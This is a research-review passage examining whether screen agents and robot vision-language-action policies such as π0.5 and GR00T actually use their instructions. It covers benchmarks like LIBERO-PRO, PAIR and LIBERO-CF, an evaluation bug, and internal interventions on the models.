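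OSWorld-G, a test of finding elements on desktop screens, includes 54 instructions whose target is absent, and it gives credit on these only for a refusal. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) reports that Gemini-2.5-Pro refused 38.9% of them, Jedi-7B refused 7.4%, and some models refused none. According to *AdaGround* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B wrote in 12 of the 54 cases that the element was not on the screen, but got no credit because the scoring program accepts only a separate refusal signal. Reading an agent's written answer can therefore help show whether it overlooked the missing element or noticed the absence but answered in the wrong format.

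### The same request in ten users' apps

A researcher can also change the screen without damaging it. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) filled simulated phone apps with content for ten different users. Their method, PAIR, uses the interests in a user's profile to select posts, songs, places and other items, usually about 20 per list. Each app's menus and functions stay the same. A typical task is to open a particular post in the Reddit feed or play a recently heard song in Spotify.

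Each of ten apps has three task templates. Some versions use a common target, which appears in every user's app, and the same instruction for everyone. Others use a personal target from the user's own content, so the instruction differs between users. In both cases, the instruction either names the target or describes it indirectly. This gives 3 × 10 × 2 × 2 = 120 tasks per user and 1,200 in total.

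Six agents completed 50.0% of the tasks on average, and success ranged from 43.8% to 53.1% depending on the user. The gap was 13.6 points for personal targets and 6.9 for common ones. Only the common targets keep both the request and the target fixed, so the 6.9-point gap is the relevant one for a paired comparison.

This difference of 6.9 points, or 25 of the 360 runs with common targets per user, is too small to show that some users' apps were harder overall. If every run independently had a 53.5% chance of success, the best and worst of ten users would differ by about 8 points on average. The real calculation is more complicated because all users share the same tasks and agents, but a difference of this size is not surprising.

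Results for individual tasks did change between users. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 48.5% of all tasks, but only 22.5% of the 120 combinations of template, target type and instruction type worked for all ten users. At least 35 combinations must therefore have worked for some users and failed for others. Random sampling can't explain this, because the agents always chose their most likely output. However, these figures include personal targets, for which the request also changed, so a separate figure for common targets would be more useful here.

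Park and colleagues also divided the tasks into subgoals. Agents' success rate was about 12 percentage points lower for subgoals on screens with user-specific content than for subgoals on screens that look the same for everyone. However, the subgoals themselves differ. Finding one post in a feed may be harder than opening a menu, even if the feed never changes.

A training experiment provides better evidence that familiar screens matter. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to imitate successful demonstrations from eight other users. Its success rate rose from 74.6% to 92.3% on subgoals with the same screen for everyone, but only from 67.6% to 71.9% on those with user-specific content. The share of combinations that worked for all ten users fell from 22.5% to 20.0%. Imitation evidently improved the model's navigation of the fixed parts of the apps much more than its ability to find items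 in changing lists. Further training that compared outcomes between users raised success on user-specific subgoals to 77.7% and the share of combinations that worked for all ten users to 27.5%. However, earlier results from the test users had influenced the choice of training tasks.

PAIR avoids several problems of masking and cropping. The target is intact, and the agent should find it, even if it has to scroll. The simulator checks which item the agent opened, so a click on a neighbouring item doesn't count. The neighbours can't reveal a fixed position, because the lists differ in content and their order is shuffled. Park and colleagues used a 14% tolerance in a separate analysis of real users' recorded screens, but not in these tests.

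The results still don't measure memory directly. A common target may be visible at once for one user and far down the list for another, and agents chose wrong items more often before the target had come into view. Qwen3-VL-30B, for example, opened a Reddit post with a similar title instead of scrolling further. Its error can be explained by ending the search too early, without assuming that it remembered a position. Comparing where an agent taps for different users would help distinguish these explanations. Tapping the same place whatever item was there would be evidence of replay, while tapping similar titles in different places would suggest that the agent had read the list and chosen badly.

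## Blank, nonsensical and changed instructions in robot policies

PAIR changes what a phone agent sees without damaging its task. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had earlier made similar changes to LIBERO's robot tasks in *LIBERO-PRO*. They recoloured, resized or moved objects, changed the surroundings, or reworded the instruction, for example with "grab" instead of "pick up". They also set new tasks using objects and actions from the training data. Then they ran three robot policies, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, 50 times on each altered task.

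With reworded instructions, the policies succeeded about as often as on the original tasks, averaging between 82% and 98% depending on the policy and the suite. On the new tasks, no policy averaged more than about 2% on any suite.

In a separate demonstration, Zhou and colleagues told a policy to put the salad dressing in the basket, then replaced the instruction with strings such as "xxx". The arm made the same movement and still delivered the salad dressing. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the policy relies on the visual context and memorised movements, and disregards the instruction's meaning.

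The demonstration is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. It covers one task from LIBERO-Object, where the scene already identifies the task, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran. It also can't show what the arm would do if told to fetch something else. The scores on the new tasks seemed to show this.

### A fault in the delivery of the instructions

Chen and colleagues discovered that LIBERO-PRO's released evaluation program gave the policy the original instructions on reworded and new tasks, while the simulator checked for the altered task. LIBERO-PRO stores each altered instruction inside a task file, but the program took the instruction from the file's name, which still had the original wording. LIBERO-PRO's maintainers have acknowledged the fault.

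Suppose the original task is to pick up the bottle and the new one is to pick up the bowl. The policy still receives "pick up the bottle", does so and gets no credit. A policy that followed instructions perfectly would score 0%, so a score near zero does not show whether the policy follows instructions. In a rewording test, the same error means the policy repeats the original task with the original sentence, so its score should not fall, whether or not it can handle the rewording.

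The published results fit this explanation. On LIBERO-Long, π0 has exactly the same success rate with original and reworded instructions on nine of the ten tasks, including one at 22%, one at 74% and two at 88%. That would be a strange coincidence if the policy had received different sentences. The rates match less closely on other suites, so the results don't prove that the fault affected every published run.

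The tests with moved or altered objects keep the original instruction, so the fault doesn't affect them. With moved objects, OpenVLA and π0 failed almost every time, and π0.5's average success rate ranged from 8% to 38%. The 38%, on LIBERO-Goal, averages four tasks that π0.5 nearly always completed and six that it never completed.

The fault is also no reason to dismiss the nonsense demonstration, because Chen and colleagues describe the fault only for the reworded and new tasks, and Zhou and colleagues reported the nonsensical strings separately. Zhou and colleagues don't explain how the strings reached the policy, but a later experiment makes their observation plausible. When *DeRail* (2026) replaced the instruction with "remain still.", OpenVLA-OFT still completed 96.2% of LIBERO-Object episodes, almost as many as with no instruction.

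Chen and colleagues corrected the evaluation program and ran 500 episodes per suite and condition. They also added a manipulation check, which tests whether the altered cue reaches the model and whether the altered task can be done. A scripted program read the target from the delivered instruction and used the object's true position in the simulator to attempt the task. It completed 90 of 100 new tasks on LIBERO-Object.

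| Suite | Policy | Original | Reworded | Positions swapped | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | π0.5 | 98.4% | 98.0% | 46.6% | 53.0% |
| Spatial | GR00T-N1.7 | 93.6% | 88.8% | 1.2% | 51.4% |
| Object | π0.5 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 18.2% | 11.0% |
| Object | GR00T-N1.7 | 95.6% | 97.6% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| Goal | π0.5 | 96.4% | 94.6% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
| Goal | GR00T-N1.7 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
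| Long | π0.5 | 91.8% | 90.8% | 9.4% | 17.0% |
| Long | GR00T-N1.7 | 89.0% | 88.4% | 0.2% | 10.2% |

The original claim that the policies fail almost completely on new tasks was wrong, most clearly on LIBERO-Spatial, where both policies complete about half of them. But both still do far worse than on the original tasks. On LIBERO-Object, the scripted program succeeds 90% of the time and π0.5 only 11%, so neither a missing instruction nor an impossible task can explain π0.5's low score. The other suites lack this check, and some of their new tasks may be harder than the originals.

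The correction does not change the high scores for rewordings, but these rewordings are mild. *RoboThink* (2026) used a wider range of rewordings from the LIBERO-Para collection, such as "The stove needs to be on now" for "turn on the stove", and its policy failed in about half of its episodes. Performance recovered when another model first rewrote the indirect requests as plain commands. A policy can evidently handle "grab" in place of "pick up" and still fail when a familiar request is worded in an unfamiliar way.

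### What the arm did instead

A success rate does not distinguish an arm that brings the wrong object from one that stops in mid-air. To tell such failures apart, Chen and colleagues examined π0.5's behaviour in 381 additional episodes, which they call probes, each with a deliberate change to the instruction, the scene or both. An annotator compared the arm's behaviour with the original task, the changed task and the other tasks in the training data, then assigned one of seven labels. The table merges these labels into five outcomes.

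| Suite and change | Probes | Original task | Another learned task | Mixture | Correct or nearly so | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Goal: object named | 33 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Goal: destination | 21 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Goal: several of these | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Goal: only the first part kept | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long: one of two objects | 30 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
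| Long: destination | 30 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Long: instruction from another task | 12 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Spatial: object named | 30 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Spatial: description of the bowl's location | 60 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 5 |
| Spatial: destination | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Object: positions swapped | 30 | 25 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Object: target shifted by 10 cm | 30 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 25 | 1 |
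| Object: swapped and shifted | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 381 | 200 | 59 | 5 | 101 | 16 |

In 69% of the probes, the arm performed the original task, another learned task or a mixture of the two, which Chen and colleagues call "retrieval-like" outcomes. It did what the changed task required, or nearly did, in 27% of the probes, and moved without a recognisable aim in 4%.

A second annotator independently labelled 117 of the episodes and agreed with the first on whether the behaviour was retrieval-like in 91% of them. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.78. As a further check, Chen and colleagues took 99 Goal episodes labelled retrieval-like and used an automatic comparison to find the demonstration closest to the path of the arm and the objects in each. In 87 episodes, that demonstration came from the task the annotator had named.

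The 69% retrieval-like rate for π0.5 depends on which changes the researchers chose to test, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would fail in ordinary use. A familiar behaviour can still be correct in two kinds of probe, the 10 cm shift and the new description of the bowl's location, and these account for 72 of the 101 correct outcomes. In the other 291 probes, 87% of outcomes were retrieval-like and 10% were correct. On the same full set of 381 probes, 73% of GR00T-N1.7's episodes were retrieval-like, 14% were correct or nearly so, and 13% collapsed.

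Of the 59 switches to another learned task, 44 happened on LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene. When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of the instruction at once, the arm carried out a different learned task in 21 of 30 episodes and the original one in 7. In one example with a smaller change, the instruction named a plate instead of a bowl as the object to put on the cabinet, but the arm still put the bowl there.

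### Why the policy isn't ignoring language

Instructions affect which of the ten Goal tasks π0.5 chooses. It normally completes the requested task in 96.4% of episodes, but often switches to another when the wording changes. The task it switches to is also related to the new wording. Chen and colleagues examined 45 episodes in which the arm had switched tasks, and ranked the ten training instructions by their surface similarity to the changed one. In 22 episodes, the arm carried out the task with the most similar instruction, compared with the four or five expected by chance.

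These results support the claim that policies recall familiar behaviour, but contradict the claim that they ignore language. They fit the instruction shortcut described earlier, in which the instruction influences which familiar behaviour the policy selects but doesn't ensure that it's the right one.

"Recalled" here refers to a whole task, not an individual demonstration. When the target moved by 10 cm, the arm followed it in 25 of 30 episodes, so it wasn't replaying fixed coordinates. The check against the nearest demonstration recorded only which task that demonstration came from, not how closely the arm reproduced it.

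The evidence for an instruction shortcut is also weaker outside LIBERO-Goal. On LIBERO-Spatial, the arm kept to the original destination in all 30 episodes where the instruction named a new one. These probes can't show whether this happened because the changed instruction still most resembled the original or because the scene alone triggered the familiar task.

### Exchanging the policy's internal state

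π0.5 consists of a vision-language model, which processes the image and the instruction, and a smaller network that generates the movement from the first model's internal state. Chen and colleagues compared this state for a changed instruction with the states for the ten training instructions, using the same image throughout. In 34 of the 45 episodes just mentioned, the closest state belonged to the task that the arm carried out, compared with 22 for surface similarity.

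A match like this could be a by-product of the choice, so while π0.5 worked on one LIBERO-Object task, they replaced its internal state at every step with one computed from the instruction and first image of another task. They ran four trials for each of the 50 pairs of tasks in which the second task's object was also in the first task's scene. The arm ended nearer to the second task's object than to the first's in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. For GR00T-N1.7, this happened in 121 of 200 trials, and again in none without the replacement.

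The state that guides the arm therefore carries information about which task to do. But the replacement contained another scene's image as well as another instruction, so we can't attribute the redirection to the instruction alone. The replacement also stayed fixed while the arm moved, which may be why neither policy completed either task in any of these trials.

Two smaller experiments by Chen and colleagues separate the effect of the instruction from that of the image. The first kept the LIBERO-Goal image fixed, substituted the state produced by a different instruction, and measured how the next predicted movement changed. The change had an average similarity of 0.44 to the demonstrated movement for the substituted task and 0.18 to those for other tasks, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The second used recorded images from a real arm. Exchanging the instruction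 redirected the predicted movement to another target in about three quarters of 48 pairs, while exchanging the image did so in about one fifth.

The second result would be very hard to explain if the policies ignored language. But the real arm had learned to fetch four different objects from the same layout, so the image alone didn't determine its task. Its training data therefore encouraged it to use the instructions, unlike the data in most LIBERO suites.

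### Retraining with the missing cases

If gaps in the training data cause the failures, filling those gaps should make the failures less frequent. Chen and colleagues mirrored LIBERO scenes, replayed the demonstrated movements in mirrored form, and kept the replays that still completed the task. The same instruction now required different movements in different scenes. They also presented each demonstration and its altered counterpart in the same training step.

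When object positions were swapped, training on paired new demonstrations raised average success over the four suites from 36% to 59%. The comparison policy had the same number of training steps and examples per step, and each figure averages three training runs. The new demonstrations without pairing raised success to 56%, so pairing contributed little here. When Chen and colleagues trained on all the original demonstrations instead of a quarter of them, success with swapped positions hardly changed on three suites and fell on LIBERO-Object.

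On new tasks, average success rose only from 21% to 28%. The mirrored scenes had changed where things were, but not what the instruction asked for. On LIBERO-Spatial, the improvement closely followed the training data. When the instruction named a new destination, the official π0.5 still completed the original placement in 29 of 30 episodes, while the retrained version did so in 3. When it named a new object, the official version completed the original task in 22 of 30 episodes and the retrained version in 21. Every LIBERO-Spatial instruction names the same black bowl, so the policy did not need to use the object's name to learn that suite.

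Another way to fill the gap is to add new tasks in the same scene. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) kept the layout fixed and varied the task π0.5 was told to do. Training on added demonstrations raised success from 0% to 90% with a single new task, but only to 28% with many. A single new task may require little more than memorising a new movement, but when many tasks share a layout, the policy has to use the instruction to tell them apart.

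### New requests in familiar scenes

Fang and colleagues' benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 new instructions for scenes based on LIBERO's layouts. Some name an object that was only part of the background in training, and others name a type of object the policy has never handled. Fang and colleagues recorded whether the gripper touched the named object and whether it touched the object used in the scene's usual task. The gripper can touch both in one episode, so the two percentages of episodes can add up to more than 100%.

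| Policy | Touched named object | Touched usual object | Completed new task | Completed usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

These results also show that the drop in a policy's score under blank instructions is a poor measure of how well it follows instructions. Without instructions, π0 lost far more of its LIBERO score than π0.5 did, but the two touched the named object about equally often when the instruction asked for something new. π0 needed an instruction to complete its usual tasks, but in most episodes it still went to the usual object when the instruction named another.

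*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports an even stronger preference on LIBERO-Object. When the instruction named another valid object in the same scene, four robot models went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%.

Some of these failures could be due to a lack of skill. To check, Fang and colleagues repeated one part of LIBERO-CF after removing the usual object from the scene. The three policies then touched the named object in 64.4% of episodes instead of 39.0%, and their average success rate doubled from 20% to 40%. Evidently, they were capable of more of the new tasks than they completed with the usual object present. However, part of the gain may be trivial, because removing an object leaves fewer wrong choices.

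A second intervention amplifies the effect of the instruction. If a₁ is the movement a policy predicts with the instruction and a₀ the one it predicts without it, the robot carries out

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀),

where ω is greater than 1. For a policy that ignored its instructions, a₁ and a₀ would be the same and ω would change nothing. With ω = 1.5, π0.5 touched the named object in 40.5% of episodes instead of 30.8%. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 4.7% to 5.8%, even with ω = 3. So the instruction does influence π0.5, though often too weakly to override the scene, whereas OpenVLA-OFT comes close to ignoring it. "Language is ignored" may be nearly true of one policy and false of another.

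The influence of an instruction also depends on when it arrives. *RoboThink* corrected a wrong instruction after the arm had carried out three short sequences of movements, and its policy then completed the corrected task in 7% of episodes. When the arm retraced its movements before attempting the corrected task, the policy succeeded in 91%. It could follow the corrected instruction from a familiar starting position but seldom from the middle of another task.

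### Instructions that don't fit the scene

An instruction can also be impossible to carry out in the scene. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built ICBench from LIBERO to test how policies respond when the instruction contradicts what the cameras show. The policies still took actions that looked plausible in the scene, a behaviour the paper calls linguistic blindness. In *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?* (2026), policies that had learned LIBERO-Goal tasks one after another still started to act in 83% to 92% of episodes with impossible instructions. One policy reached the original goal in 50.8% of those episodes.

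A policy that carries on after its instruction is altered may still have read the new one. LIBERO's demonstrations all show an arm completing a task, so a policy trained only on them has no example of declining one. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem in screen agents, some of which mentioned that a request was impossible and then proceeded anyway. Robot policies usually produce no text that would show whether they had registered the instruction.

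*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff, 2026) examines the internal states of π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7. Both reacted little when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene, but strongly when it was blank or gave a wrong direction. "Blindness" is therefore too broad a term for these two models, because some words affect them much more than others.

A policy that ignores an impossible or irrelevant instruction may do something other than the scene's usual task. *DeRail* describes many LIBERO-Object episodes in which the arm was told to remain still but carried out a recognisable task other than the original one. These episodes count as failures in the success rate, as they would if the arm had stayed still.

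### Colour words that trigger a direction

A single habit can make a policy right every time with one kind of instruction and wrong almost every time with another. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) demonstrates this with a red object and a blue object in a top and a bottom position. During training, "red" went with a downward movement. The researchers put the red object at the top to test colour words, and used another layout to test "top" and "bottom". The policies had seen every object and position in training, so unfamiliar movements can't explain the errors. The table gives the share of trials in which the arm chose the right object.

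| Policy | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

Random choice would give 50% in each column. A policy that ignored the words could score higher or lower than that, but its scores for "top" and "bottom" would add up to 100%. If it chose the top object with probability p whatever the instruction, it would be right with probability p for "top" and 1 − p for "bottom". The same holds for "red" and "blue".

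GR00T-N1.6's colour scores add up to only 10%. It nearly always chose the wrong object for both "red" and "blue", so it must have distinguished the two words. It had apparently learned to move down for "red" and up for "blue", regardless of where the colours were. Its perfect scores for "top" and "bottom" aren't evidence of grounding either, because always moving up for "top" and down for "bottom" gives the right answer every time.

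Being-H0.5's scores add up to 130% and 140%. It made some use of the instruction but tended to choose the top object. π0.5's sums of 115% and 105% are close to what a policy that ignored the words would score, but π0.5 often stopped before reaching either object, possibly because the word and the image prompted opposite movements.

### Keeping the instruction and changing the image

In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse test by keeping the instruction fixed and changing the image. They trained a small policy on short movements with instructions such as "move downward to approach the target". They then gave the policy the usual image, no image, an unrelated image from the same scene, or an image from a movement in the opposite direction. They tested 100 cases in each condition and counted how often the arm moved in the instructed direction, which would happen 50% of the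 time by chance.

| Image | Moved in the instructed direction |
|---|---|
| Usual image | 98% |
| No image | 63% |
| Unrelated image from the same scene | 66% |
| Image from the opposite movement | 35% |

With the opposite image, the arm moved against its instruction in about two thirds of cases. A policy that relied on the image alone would have done so nearly every time, because the usual image goes with the right direction in 98% of cases. The words must therefore have had some effect. The policy also did somewhat better than chance without an image, although missing images were unfamiliar and may have disrupted its behaviour.

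Lin and colleagues count every departure from the instructed direction as a failure to follow language, which is too strict for the opposite images. If the instruction is to move down towards the target and the image shows the target above the gripper, the arm can't obey both parts of the instruction. An instruction without a target, such as "move down 10 cm", would remove this ambiguity because the right direction would be the same whatever the image showed.

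## Perceiving a cue and acting on it

When Lin and colleagues showed their robot policy an image from the opposite movement, the arm usually moved against its instruction. This shows that the instruction didn't determine the movement, but not why. The policy may not have perceived the instruction, may have perceived it without using it, or may have used it but followed a stronger cue.

In the photo app example, suppose an agent in the editor receives "Share the photo" but taps "Save". It may have failed to recognise the "Share" button. It may be able to name the right button if asked, but choose its taps from the look of the screen alone. Or the instruction may have raised the probability of tapping "Share" from 5% to 40%, leaving "Save" more likely at 60%. The user sees the same wrong tap in each case, but the explanations lead to different predictions over many such failures.

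| Explanation | Asked about the cue directly | Cue blocked | Competing cue blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not perceived | Wrong answer | No change | No improvement |
| Perceived but not used | Right answer | No change | No improvement |
| Used but overruled | Right answer | Fewer correct actions | More correct actions |

Some agents may fit none of the rows. For example, an agent that uses the cue only when no other cue is available would behave the same if the researcher blocked that cue, but would perform better if the researcher blocked the competing cue.

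### A screenshot and a page structure that disagree

Many screen agents receive each page as both a screenshot and a structure, a text description of the page's elements supplied by the browser or operating system. The two can differ, for instance when a price changes just after the program has captured the structure. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used such differences to separate what a model can read from what it reports.

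Their test has 735 probes. Each is a question about the state of a marked region on a real screen, with a fixed set of answers. Of these, 120 are about text on a web page, and 110 are about the type of a control, such as an icon, on a phone or desktop. Another 30 use plainly visible phone controls, and 250 use phone elements that may exist only in the structure. The remaining 225 use disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found on 38 live websites and left unedited. The correct answer is always what the screen shows.

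In one probe, the researchers kept a control's on-screen label as "Reservations" but changed its text in the structure to "Budget Truck". The table shows how they varied one source at a time.

| Condition | Screenshot | Structure | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Reservations | Reservations | Whether the model can do the task |
| Structure changed | Reservations | Budget Truck | Which source it follows |
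| Screenshot changed | Budget Truck | Reservations | Whether it responds to the image |
| Screenshot only | Reservations | None | Whether it can read the screen |
| Structure only | None | Reservations | Whether it can read the structure |
| No evidence | Text covered | None | What it guesses |

The no-evidence condition matters because travel sites often have a "Reservations" button, so a model might guess that answer. Zhang and colleagues don't report separate results for this condition, but in a similar test with blurred targets and no structure, two models chose correctly between two options 54% and 59% of the time, so they could infer little from the rest of the page.

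Their main measure is the Perception-Fusion Gap (PFG). Let C be the set of probes that a model answers correctly from the screenshot alone. Then

PFG = (1/|C|) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = bᵢ], summed over the probes i in C.

Here ŷᵢ is the model's answer when it gets both the screenshot and the changed structure, and bᵢ is the false value in that structure. The gap is the share of correctly read probes on which the model still outputs the false value.

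Suppose a model reads eight of ten buttons correctly from the screenshot alone. With the changed structure added, it reports the false label for four of those eight and for the other two. It follows the structure on six of the ten buttons, and its gap is 4/8 = 0.5. A second model reads only four of the ten correctly from the screenshot. With the structure added, it still reports those four correctly and follows the structure on the other six. It follows the structure as often as the first model, but its gap is 0/4 = 0. Its problem is reading the screen, and relying on the structure may be the best it can do.

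### How often the models reported the false text

The table gives the results for web text. "Strict gap" counts only the probes that a model answered correctly from a tight crop around the target.

| Model | Correct from screenshot alone | Followed the false structure | Gap | Strict gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 41% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92% | 51% | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| gpt-5.4 | 93% | 55% | 0.51 | – |
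| gpt-5.4-nano | 90% | 61% | 0.57 | – |
| gpt-4o | 92% | 72% | 0.69 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85% | 77% | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| InternVL3-8B | 89% | 79% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Poor reading can't explain most of these errors, but it could explain much of the gap for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With two options, a model that can't read a label will still guess it correctly about half the time, so this model's 86% could consist of 72% that it read and 14% that it guessed. If it followed the structure on all the labels it guessed correctly, those labels would account for more than half of its gap.

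The tight crop was meant to detect models that infer the text from the rest of the page, but it also reduces this problem. Accuracy on the crops was between 91% and 93%, so at most about 7% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers were lucky guesses. Even if the model followed the structure in all of those cases, it must still have reported the false text for about 29% of the labels it had actually read. Zhang and colleagues added this check after running the OpenAI models, so there are no crop results for them.

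The unedited pages matter because the edited ones might be unrealistic. On some unedited pages, a clock, counter or price ticker had changed between the capture of the page's structure and the screenshot. Four models reported the outdated value in 38% to 88% of cases, although they read 94% to 96% of the unedited probes correctly from the screenshot alone. This result rests on only 42 probes from 11 websites. When a descriptive label or tooltip disagreed with the screenshot instead, the models followed it in at most 8% of cases. Those cases may have been easier because a page's structure normally contains the visible text as well.

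A model with a large gap on text doesn't necessarily rely on the structure for everything. On 114 phone elements that two people had confirmed were missing from the screen, three models classified between 75% and 99% as visible when the structure listed them. Qwen3-VL-30B did so for only 19%, despite having one of the largest gaps on web text. Most of the models also relied on the screenshot to tell whether a phone control was an icon, image or switch.

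Two people who saw both sources chose the false value in only 3% of cases, but their task was to pick the value on the screen, while the models' prompt didn't specify which source to follow. When Zhang and colleagues told gpt-5.4 that the screenshot was authoritative, its gap fell from 0.51 to 0.05. Much of its gap therefore reflects which source it follows by default.

### Overruled or never consulted

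The gap shows that the model can read the screen, but not whether it used the screenshot while the false text was present. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it did, and that the text then overrode the visual information. They erased the false value from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal input and left the rest of the structure in place. The model then gave the answer on the screen in 63% of the cases where it had previously followed the structure. When they erased the same amount of random text instead, it did so in 3%.

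This shows that the false value caused the errors. However, a model that uses the screenshot only when the structure lacks an answer would behave the same way. Zhang and colleagues also calculated how strongly small changes to the image would affect the answer, and found some effect in every probe. This is weak evidence, because nearly every input to a neural network affects its output, and the calculation covered the whole image rather than the target.

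The blurred targets provide better evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated a false value from the structure 84% of the time when the target was unreadable, compared with 45% when it was clear. For InternVL3-8B, the figures were 92% and 72%. A readable target evidently makes the models less likely to follow the structure, so they use the image to some extent. The comparison is loose, since the figures for clear targets match those for a larger set of probes. It also doesn't show what happened in the individual cases where the models repeated the false value.

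The same model can also favour different cues depending on how it has to answer. In phone tests, Zhang and colleagues swapped the text of two elements in the structure and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to tap one of them. It followed the false structure in 98% of cases when it answered with the element's text, in 90% when it gave the element's number in the list, and in 11% when it gave a screen position. Aguvis-7B, which also answers with positions, followed the false structure in at most 4% of cases. This is the model that nearly always repeated its click on masked screens in Agent-ScanKit.

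When Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered with positions, it could still use the structure, and did so when the screen showed no competing answer. When it was asked for an element that existed only in the structure, it tapped that element in 84% of cases. Its answers with positions were often poor, with 43% wrong even when the screen and the structure agreed.

These tests all set pixels against page structure, but none sets either against the user's instruction. A model with a gap of 0.75 might still carry out every request it understood, and a model with no gap might tap "Save" when told to share. A researcher could adapt the design by first checking that the model can point out the button the instruction refers to, then giving that instruction on a screen where another action is usual. Most robot policies can't say in words which object an instruction refers to, so researchers have to look at where the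 arm goes and what happens inside the model.

### Three places where a gripper can close

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* compares six robot policies on five LIBERO-Object tasks. It records where the gripper first closes and counts a "reach" if that first close is on the requested object.

One test swapped the requested object with another without changing the instruction. Five of the six policies then closed the gripper at the object's old position in 796 of 800 episodes. As in Chen and colleagues' nine trials, either the scene or the instruction could have led the arm there.

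The other test keeps the scene but asks for a different object in it. A scene shortcut would take the arm to where it usually goes in that scene, an instruction shortcut to where the requested object stood in its own training task, and grounded use to where the object is now. The researchers chose scenes in which these three places differ. The table shows the share of episodes in which the gripper closed at each place, out of 200 per test, or 100 for OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA.

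| Policy | Object moved: its usual place | Object moved: the object | New request: scene's usual place | New request: object's usual place | New request: the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 100% | 0% | 83.5% | 15% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 99.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| π0 | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
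| π0.5 | 60.5% | 21% | 18% | 78.5% | 1% |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mainly follow the scene, while the three π models mainly follow the instruction to a remembered place. SmolVLA and π0.5 also take the other shortcut in a minority of episodes. Five of these policies would have looked the same in the test with the moved object.

These results suggest that some of the apparent scene shortcuts in *Encoded but Not in Control* may have been instruction shortcuts. In that study, π0.5 usually went for the original object when the instruction named another. In LIBERO-Object, the target is always in one of two places during training. If the old and new targets share a usual place, an instruction shortcut to that place also leads to the original object.

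### Blocking one route at a time

π0.5 was the only policy that sometimes reached the moved object. To find out whether it could locate objects more often than its behaviour suggested, the researchers examined its attention, the mechanism by which one part of the model's input draws information from another. After they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from the words "wine bottle" to the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. Averaged over nine moved objects, attention from the name to the object was 6.4 times the average for the image. For the four other policies they measured, it was at most 1.5 times the average.

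So π0.5 seemed to find the moved object, even though its arm usually went to the old place. The new location might have had no effect on the movement, or something else might have outweighed its effect. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers intervened inside the model.

π0.5 represents pieces of the image, words of the instruction and parts of the planned movement as separate units called tokens. The instruction can influence the movement by two routes. On the route through the image, the image tokens take in information from the instruction, and the action tokens then read the image tokens. On the direct route, the action tokens read the instruction tokens themselves. The researchers blocked one route at a time throughout the model, while the image and the instruction stayed the same.

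Each condition had 200 episodes with moved objects. In two of the five tasks, the moved object stood where other targets usually stand, so an agent could also have reached it by using a shortcut. The count of reaches excludes these two tasks, so its maximum is 120, not 200.

| Route blocked | Reached the moved object | Closed at its usual place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
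| Through the image | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Blocking the route through the image eliminated the reaches, so π0.5 had been using it to find the moved object. Blocking the direct route more than doubled them, so that route had been working against it. This is the pattern for a cue that is used but overruled. The additional reaches also depended on the route through the image, since only 4 were left when both routes were blocked. (Completed tasks can outnumber reaches because they include the two tasks with uncounted reaches.)

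This intervention can damage a model, but damage is unlikely to explain an improvement. With the objects in their usual places, π0.5 still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct route. In a repeat with 250 episodes, it reached the target in 213 without the route through the image. In familiar scenes, both routes led to the same place and either was usually enough, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the conflict.

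The researchers also checked that the blocks worked. When they blocked the route through the image, reordering the words of the instruction did not change the image tokens. When they blocked the direct route, altering the contents of the instruction tokens did not change the planned movement.

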